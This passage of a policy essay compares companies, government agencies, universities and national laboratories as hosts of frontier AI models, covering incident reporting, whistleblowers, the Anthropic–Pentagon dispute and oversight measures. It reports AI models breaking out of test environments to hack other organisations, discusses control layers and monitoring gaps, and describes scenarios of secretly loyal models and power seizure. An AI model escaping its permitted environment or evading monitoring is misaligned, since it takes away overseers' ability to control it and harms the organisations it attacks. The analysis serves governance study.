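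In August, OpenAI urged California to require companies to monitor new models during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thought the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for such measures. That may well be part of the motive, but the rule would still be useful, because OpenAI lacked monitoring during its tests in July.

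### What agencies tell Congress

American intelligence agencies must keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant intelligence failures, but the law sets no deadline in days. Federal agencies generally must also tell Congress about a major cybersecurity incident within seven days of having good reason to believe one has happened. Large agencies also have an inspector general, who investigates failures from inside the agency and reports to Congress.

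On paper, an agency may have to inform outsiders sooner than a company in California does. But those outsiders are a few legislators and their staff, who usually can't discuss the matter in public. An engineer at a university or a company would not hear that a certain kind of test had gone wrong, and so would not know to check their own.

The agency also has a large say in what counts as significant and how secret it is. A presidential order forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely tell whether officials have obeyed, because they would need to see the classified information.

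In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The government refused, citing national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described an engine fire and poor maintenance but revealed little about the equipment. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that this did not prove the government had deceived the judges. Still, the widows went years without learning why the aircraft crashed.

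### The Afghan spreadsheet

The British defence ministry kept a much larger failure secret from 2023 to 2025. In February 2022 an official emailed a spreadsheet to people outside the government, believing it held details of about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The file contained hidden data on nearly 19,000 applicants, many of whom feared the Taliban because they had worked with British forces.

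The ministry learned of the leak only in August 2023, when someone posted part of the data on Facebook. It went to court, and on September 1 a judge issued a "superinjunction", which forbade anyone to reveal the leak or the order. The government then began secretly moving affected Afghans to Britain, under a scheme it later estimated would cost about £850 million.

Secrecy was reasonable at first because, if the Taliban had not yet found the list, publicity would have prompted them to look for it. But the order lasted until July 15, 2025. Until then, Parliament could not debate the scheme, and its Intelligence and Security Committee did not know about the leak. Most of the people on the list did not know either, so they couldn't take precautions. The judge who lifted the order wrote that it had shut down the ordinary ways of holding a government to account.

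In 2025 a retired official, Paul Rimmer, concluded in a review that the leak had probably not added much to the danger, because the Taliban already had other ways of identifying these people. He thought the secrecy might even have made the list seem more valuable. Some Afghans and their lawyers dispute his view of the risk. Either way, the ministry had relied for nearly two years on an assessment that few outsiders could challenge.

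An agency that lost a model's weights could make the same argument for silence, since an announcement might alert other thieves that a copy was in circulation. A few weeks of silence would be reasonable. After that, each extension should require approval from someone outside the agency who can also see evidence from other sources.

### The flaw behind EternalBlue

Agencies can also gain from keeping quiet about weaknesses in other organizations' systems. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency used the tool for more than five years and had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. It kept the flaw secret because the tool was producing valuable intelligence.

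A group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A month later, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A second attack in June, which they blamed on Russia, did an estimated $10 billion in damage.

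The NSA's warning helped protect organisations that installed the patch promptly from WannaCry's main method of spreading, but many had still not installed it after two months. If the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable by 2017, but the agency would have lost the intelligence it gathered by using the flaw. The American government has a formal process in which several agencies weigh this choice, whose rules it published in November 2017.

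An agency with a model that is good at hacking would face the same choice much more often. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview so that companies could repair flaws in their software, but an intelligence agency with the same model would want to keep some of the flaws it found secret for its own use, and its list of unrepaired flaws would also be worth stealing.

### Texas A&M's unreported infection

Universities have their own reasons to stay quiet, mostly concerning grants and reputation. In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, after cleaning a chamber used to expose mice to the bacteria. The worker recovered with treatment.

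The university should have reported the infection at once to the federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the most dangerous germs and toxins. It did so only in April 2007, after Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored research on biological weapons, asked for its records. Hammond then learned that three other workers had shown signs of exposure to Q fever, another disease on the program's list.

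The government stopped all of Texas A&M's work on these agents in the summer of 2007, and inspectors found further violations. The university agreed to pay $1 million in 2008, then by far the largest penalty of its kind. A prompt report would probably have led to an inspection and some extra training.

Hammond could get the records because Texas A&M is a state university and Texas has a public records law. Nobody could have used that law to get records from a private university or a company. Federal agencies are subject to a similar law, but they can withhold anything properly classified. State universities may therefore be the easiest hosts for an outsider to investigate, but only if someone requests the records.

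### One rule for all three hosts

The Select Agent Program is unusual because it binds universities, companies and government laboratories alike. Any of them must report a theft, loss or release immediately and send a written account within seven days. A worker's possible exposure counts as a release, so they must report it even if nobody has fallen ill.

The programme oversees more than 200 organisations and typically receives between 100 and 250 reports a year, most of them about possible exposures. These should provide the best available comparison of the three hosts, but the programme's annual reports do not appear to break them down by type of institution. Even if they did, a careful laboratory that reported every torn glove would look worse than one that reported only illnesses.

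The Army had a failure that lasted much longer than the one at Texas A&M. For more than ten years, its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation, but some were still alive. Nearly 200 laboratories received suspect material before a private company in Maryland noticed live spores in May 2015 and alerted the authorities. Dugway hadn't reported the problem because it didn't know about it. Its own tests had missed the live spores.

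A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever weights leave their permitted servers or a model reaches a system outside its permitted environment, even if nobody is hurt. It would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May. It would also produce many reports of trivial events, and an office with a handful of staff would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

### Staff who speak out

Reporting laws do little if managers never learn of a failure or decide to hide it. Outsiders then depend on employees to report it, and the legal protection for those employees differs between universities, companies and government agencies.

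| | Company covered by SB 53 | American intelligence agency | University with federal grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom staff can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | The inspector general and, by a set procedure, the intelligence committees | Congress, inspectors general, the funding agency and responsible managers |
| What they can do about retaliation | Sue, and possibly recover legal fees | Complain to an inspector general, usually without access to a court | Complain to an inspector general, then sue |
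| A weakness | The special protection covers only staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | Going to the press with secrets is a crime | Students who are not employees may not qualify |

SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the people it covers. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and give monthly updates on what they have done about a complaint. But the law protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

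SB 53's list of people staff can report to does not include the press or independent safety evaluators. This omission became important around the beginning of October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. According to Duball, one of the three confirmed that they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that reviewed the Hugging Face attack.

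OpenAI said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and its *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The company can fairly argue that it can't protect its methods if each employee decides what outsiders may see. But it had limited the evaluators' review to one week of activity, and they depended on its staff to understand what had happened. Their next contact will probably be more careful about volunteering information, even when the evaluators need it.

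A similar dispute followed the 2023 breach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign spies. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document about safety with three outside researchers for comment, and that his memo to the board was part of the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

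Agency staff can report concerns about secret work through official channels, but doing so does not always keep them safe. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general and to congressional staff about a wasteful surveillance programme, and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 the government charged him under the Espionage Act over documents he had kept. The following year it dropped the serious charges and accepted a guilty plea to a minor computer offence, but by then he had lost his career at the agency. Protection for intelligence employees has improved since, and in 2018 Congress extended it to contractors, a group that had included Snowden.

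At a university, a professor with tenure is hard to dismiss and can usually speak freely about unclassified work. But the person most likely to see an agent misbehave at night is a doctoral student, who needs that professor's reference to get a job.

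## Who can check or stop the host

Incident-reporting rules determine who is told about a failure, but those people often can't make the host stop. This matters most when the host itself is the problem. A company or agency with excellent security can still use a model to spy on people it shouldn't, or continue a training run that its own staff want to pause.

### What overseers can see and do

| Host | Who can restrain it | What they can see | What they can do |
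|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Board of directors | Whatever they ask managers for | Halt a project or dismiss the chief executive |
| Company | Outside auditors | What their contract allows | Report to the board |
| Company | Customers | The product they use | Take their business elsewhere |
| Company | Regulators and courts | Required reports, and evidence they demand | Impose fines, restrict exports or order changes |
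| Agency | Congressional committees | Secret briefings and documents | Cut funding or change the law |
| Agency | Inspector general | Nearly all files and staff | Recommend changes and report to Congress |
| Agency | Courts | Only the cases that reach them | Stop an unlawful practice |
| University | Funders | Proposals and progress reports | Withhold or end a grant |
| University | Review committees | Plans that researchers must submit | Refuse permission |
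| University | Journals | The finished paper | Decline to publish it |

Few of the people who might check a host can both see clearly what it is doing and give it orders. A company's directors formally can do both. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

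It is unclear how much power the US government has over AI companies, because reported practice differs from the official rules. An executive order of June 2, 2026 gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the scheme as voluntary. But VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

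Such a review may well stop dangerous releases, but outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they had a dispute with its developer. Some analysts saw both motives in the June export controls on Anthropic, according to defence-industry.eu's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*. A review before release also comes too late if a model causes trouble in testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

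### Overseeing a secret agency

Members of Congress sometimes reveal what an agency has told them in private. In June, Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had said in a private briefing that Anthropic's Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the NSA has made no official statement. If Warner is right, the test is important evidence about how safely an agency could hold a frontier model, but the public has only his account of it.

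Agencies have sometimes interfered with their overseers. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the CIA's interrogation programme. Inspectors general have wide access, but the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

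Courts can order an agency to stop only if someone brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret programme has affected them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the agency was monitoring them. Edward Snowden's leaks began four months later and gave other plaintiffs the evidence they needed.

### Grants, committees and journals

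The people who oversee university research have mostly worried about patients and germs. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key methods out of two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The board dropped its objection a few months later after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out in 2012. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments of this kind for three years.

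A funder can therefore stop expensive work, at least when the laboratory has no other source of money. But a researcher who further trains a published biological model on public virus genomes may need very little money, and often no committee's permission, because the work involves no patients or live viruses. Journals have even less influence because they see the work after the researcher has finished it, and a researcher can put the weights online without publishing a paper.

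### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after several companies' models had broken into other organisations that summer, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two-page accord describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

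| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who run the internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, and make sure they don't hack other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
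| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems |

The first layer would fill a gap, since OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the later layers could easily depend on the first. Suppose each of the first three layers misses 20% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of problems get past all three. But if the internal team and the auditor work entirely from the first layer's records, they can't find anything it failed to record, so at least 20% get past. An auditor should therefore look for unmonitored activity as well as read the monitoring reports.

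The accord has no legal force. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. A company that signed the accord and then ignored it might face a claim that it had misled the public, which is part of California's case against OpenAI, but that would enforce a safety promise only indirectly.

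The highest authority in the scheme is a committee of the company's own board. Directors generally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and a delay that protects the public can cost shareholders a lot of money. The accord's controls are for companies, so a government agency that runs one of their models on its own computers has not made the same commitments.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

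A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has shown how far a company can restrain a government. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

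According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree on February 24, 2026. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

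The Pentagon argues that commanders can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to how they use it. Officials cited an episode, recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. The Pentagon also worries that Anthropic could train new refusals into each version of the model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

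Anthropic replied that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. It also said it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it on classified systems, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but struck down the designation under one law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

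On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that somebody may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority thought the word covered even restrictions that a company builds in openly and with good intentions, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts.

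Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of a supply chain risk, which is about hidden tampering. Under the majority's reading, almost any developer that trains its model to refuse some tasks could count as a supply chain risk. But the majority had a point that a government needs to know whether its tools will work in a war, and judges are not well placed to assess that.

The designation stands for now, but on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

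Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic had little practical control over how the Pentagon used Claude. Its restrictions were promises in a contract, and Judge Lin found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see the department's use of the model. Hegseth also told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Breaking Defense reported that a June presidential memorandum orders agencies, with limited waivers, to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI.

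Anthropic's main leverage was that the government wanted its model. The NSA obtained exceptions to keep working with the company, according to Defense One (2026). That leverage will last only until a competitor with fewer objections offers an equally good model.

If suppliers can't set limits, the Pentagon has to restrain itself, and its record of doing so is poor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised jobs in responsible AI.

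### The NSA's request to stop research on codes

A government may also want to stop a company from doing certain research. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results.

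In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It is unclear whether every company had paused. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA is considering tighter restrictions.

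The companies are right that such knowledge is hard to contain, as two of them found weaknesses independently. Suppose five other groups look for the same weakness, and each has a 20% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Even so, a few months of secrecy could help if people use the time to replace vulnerable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

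The NSA tried something similar with university researchers almost 50 years earlier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Three MIT researchers soon found a practical method, RSA. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work could break arms export law, though the agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that autumn so that they would not bear the legal risk.

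In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for discussing the invention. The government lifted the order within months, after the university protested. That same year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas.

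The two sides then agreed that, from 1981, researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore its advice. This arrangement worked less well when an author's employer wanted to please the agency. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and the company agreed not to release it. But somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

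The NSA didn't stop the spread of public-key cryptography, which now protects online shopping and banking. British intelligence had discovered the main ideas in the early 1970s, but keeping them secret didn't stop Americans from discovering them too and publishing them several years later.

The state has a better chance of containing the new research than it had in the 1970s, when a mathematician needed little more than paper, could work at any university and built a career by publishing. Today the work depends on unreleased models at a few companies, which already keep secrets and need the government's goodwill. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of their commitments in the White House accord when he urged them in December to act responsibly.

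The danger is also different, because the academics of the 1970s were making communications safer, while the AI companies have found ways to attack them. That makes a temporary limit on publication easier to justify. But the NSA has its own interest, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Its public warning on December 2 suggests it took the protective role seriously this time. If it had kept quiet, as it did for years about the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue, few outsiders could have objected.

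### Secret control and the concentration of power

If one government or company secretly held a model far better than anyone else's, it could use the model against rivals, critics or its own citizens. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) Without an equal competitor, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing or a reason to expose it. The model's owner would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also be easier for someone to make the model secretly loyal to a particular person. At the extreme, a small group could seize permanent control of a country.

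Rulers and executives need other people to carry out their orders, and powerful AI would also weaken this restraint. By threatening to leave, OpenAI's staff reversed the board's 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If AI agents could do these employees' work, executives could ignore their objections, and governments could ignore soldiers and officials who refused an order.

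People who favor government control reply that elected leaders answer to more people than company directors do. Citizens can vote even if they own no shares in an AI company and buy nothing from it. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives to make military decisions, and Amodei himself wrote during the dispute that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes those decisions.

This is a good argument for letting governments set the rules in public, but a much weaker one for letting them control models in secret. Voters can't punish a government for something they don't know about, and in Britain even Parliament didn't know about the Afghan data leak for nearly two years. A government also has police and an army, so it can do more harm with a powerful model than a company can. If a company abuses its model, a government can at least prosecute it. Most of the world's people can't vote in American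 elections, though an American model could affect them.

Forethought suggests safeguards in case one project did dominate, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, making its abilities public and restricting its legal powers. It doubts that these would be enough, because a project with enormous power might abandon them, whereas a company with strong competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought says it is very uncertain about its overall view.

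To check an agency, people outside the executive branch would at least need to know which models it holds and what it does with them. The congressional intelligence committees could do the checking, but they would need their own technical staff. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency able to test the top models properly, so without that staff a committee would have to rely on the NSA to check the NSA's own use of a model.

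## National laboratories, government-guarded companies and central projects

A frontier model can belong partly to a company and partly to a government agency. Universities and companies have run America's nuclear weapons laboratories for the government since the Second World War, and in 2025 one of those laboratories installed an OpenAI model. Some people want the state to guard existing AI companies, while others have considered replacing them with a single national project. These plans are meant to combine a company's talent with an agency's protection, but a badly designed one could combine the faults of both.

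### Who does what at a national laboratory

At a contractor-operated laboratory, the government and the contractor divide the work roughly like this:

| | Government | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Owns the land, the buildings and the nuclear material | Runs them from day to day |
| Staff | Keeps a small federal office at the site | Employs the scientists and nearly everyone else |
| Clearances | Investigates people and decides | Puts its employees forward |
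| Security | Writes the rules and inspects | Carries out the rules, sometimes through a separate guard company |
| Money | Pays the costs and a fee that depends partly on performance | Can lose some of the fee, or the contract |

Triad National Security runs Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Triad's members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. As a contractor, Triad doesn't have to follow civil service pay scales, and its scientists can publish their unclassified research.

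The main attraction of using a national laboratory for AI is that the government could replace a careless contractor while keeping the weights, the building and most of the staff. It couldn't easily do that with OpenAI. A laboratory also has no public customers, so it can cut its computers off from the internet.

The main weakness is that two organisations share responsibility for security, so each can assume the other has dealt with a problem. This is partly why the cameras at the Y-12 uranium plant, which has the same arrangement, stayed broken.

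### The 1999 review of the weapons laboratories

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that China had stolen the design of a US nuclear warhead. President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of outside advisers, to examine security at the laboratories. PFIAB (1999) reported in June that the Energy Department represented the best of American science but had "the worst security record on secrecy" it had ever encountered.

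According to the panel, the laboratories had developed some of the most advanced physical security technology in the world, despite some isolated shortcomings. But it found that vetting, computer security and defences against foreign spies had been weak for decades. Managers' attitudes to security ranged from "half-hearted, grudging accommodation to smug disregard".

Reviewers had been pointing out these faults for more than 25 years. The department had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could usually wait for its sponsor to leave. In 1998 they even tried to resist a presidential directive on security. Sandia, one of the three main weapons laboratories, answered to nine different security offices within the department. Another assessment that year found that the department had no adequate way to reward or punish contractors for their everyday security,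 short of ending the whole contract.

PFIAB could not establish how much any country had stolen, and it accused both Congress and the administration of exaggerating. It also wanted the laboratories to keep working with foreign scientists, because some of those scientists had made contributions that almost nobody else could.

In March 1999, Los Alamos dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. Investigators then found that years earlier he had moved secret weapons design files to an unclassified network and copied many of them onto portable tapes, some of which they never found. The laboratory kept its classified and unclassified networks separate, but someone with access to both could move data between them. Prosecutors never showed that Lee had given anything to China. He spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised for how the government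 had treated him.

The panel mainly recommended giving the weapons work to a new, semi-autonomous organisation, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress created the NNSA, which opened in 2000. A later commission on laboratory security, which reported in May 2002, wanted each laboratory's director to be personally responsible for both science and security, as *Science and Security at Risk* in Issues in Science and Technology recounts.

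The government also showed that it could take a contract away, though slowly. The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since 1943. After more security lapses, the Energy Department made the university compete for the work, and it kept only a share in a new consortium that took over in June 2006. That October, police on a drug raid found secret Los Alamos documents that a subcontractor's employee had taken home. The break-in at Y-12 happened six years later, also under the NNSA.

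This history suggests that a weapons laboratory would be good at keeping armed thieves away from an AI model but less good at stopping its own staff from taking things. The laboratories have tightened their rules considerably since the 1999 review. But new organisations and new contractors did not fix the problem quickly, so a government AI laboratory set up on this pattern would probably have security problems in its early years.

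### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a partnership on January 30, 2025. That May, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, then one of the company's best models, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The staff installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

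Accounts differ slightly on when Venado joined a classified network, which has no connection to the internet. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), published on May 8, described the move as under way. On August 28, the laboratory announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved "earlier this year" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox puts the move in August and reports that researchers first used the model for a wide range of other science.

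No frontier model's weights are publicly known to have been kept much more securely than this, but the arrangement did little to protect o3 from theft, because OpenAI kept its own copy and sold access to it. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the company's copy in a year and, independently, a 1% chance of stealing the laboratory's. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or 10.9%, slightly more than the 10% risk from the company's copy alone. A laboratory would protect a model much better if it held the only copy.

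The arrangement does protect the laboratory's secrets, because scientists can ask o3 about nuclear weapons without sending their questions to a company's servers. But OpenAI therefore can't watch for misuse as it can with ordinary customers. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI promised to review carefully how the laboratories would use the model in nuclear security work, with advice from its researchers who hold clearances. These researchers are probably the only people at OpenAI who can find out what the model does there.

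Nothing public suggests that o3 has misbehaved at Los Alamos, but it is an old model and much weaker at hacking than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If the laboratory installed one of those models on the same network, an air gap would protect the rest of the world but not the weapons data on that network. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on magnetic tapes instead of on an accessible network, which would limit what such a model could reach.

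Moving Venado for the extra security also cut off several unclassified research projects, which is a big reason Los Alamos wanted two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for more open science. NNSA (2026) announced plans for these machines, Mission and Vision, in July. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and AI chips, far too few to train a frontier model today, so Los Alamos will have to keep getting its best models from companies.

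Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. That dependence could make the model harder to switch off if something went wrong.

### What NSPM-11 offers the companies

Most of the dangerous weights are on company servers, so the government could also send its guards there. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, takes a step in this direction. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The help on offer may include:

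- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which government and company staff attack AI systems to find weaknesses
- assistance with vetting employees
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and computer security at data centres.

Companies can't buy much of this help. A company can hire guards and good engineers, but it can't learn from public records which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has recruited. Government vetting would also avoid some of the limits on what a Californian employer can ask.

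But the partnerships are voluntary, and a company that finds the security measures too slow can decline them. The memorandum sets no minimum level of security for companies, though it orders basic AI security practices for government bodies that do national security work.

A separate clause gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for providing these bodies with enough computing power, including new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". Congress would have to provide the money. The facilities would belong to the government, so they would protect only the copies that agencies hold, unless companies also moved their models there.

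The White House also wants agencies to have the most advanced models "without delay" and to set up exchanges for sharing models and data across several secure networks. This will make the models more useful to the agencies, but it will also create more copies to guard. The hurry is worrying because the CIA hacking unit lost its tools by putting speed first.

### Who can switch off a military model?

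The same memorandum is meant to stop suppliers from interfering with models that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade such a system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

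The rule makes military sense because soldiers can't rely on a tool that its maker might turn off during a battle. It also removes a security weakness, since a foreign spy who broke into the supplier could otherwise use the off switch.

Giving an agency sole control of a model means the developer can no longer stop it if it proves dangerous. Anthropic took a worse view of Mythos 5's behaviour in hacking tests weeks after first explaining it. A developer that makes a similar discovery about a model an agency is running may understand the danger better than anyone else, but will have to persuade the agency to act. The agency might reasonably worry that the company is exaggerating to get out of a contract it dislikes.

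An agency therefore needs its own staff who can monitor the model, understand a warning and shut the model down, even at night. The memorandum requires the systems to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor and correct them. The contracts could also require agencies to respond to an urgent safety warning within hours and record their reasons if they ignore it.

Companies may be nervous about accepting protection from a government that is also their customer and regulator. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when the White House offered companies its help. An NSA team that helped secure Anthropic's servers would learn their weaknesses, and the government could use that knowledge in the next dispute. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration was working with companies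 on secret safety measures, while legislators complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc". A published agreement on what government teams may do with what they learn would make it easier for companies to accept their help.
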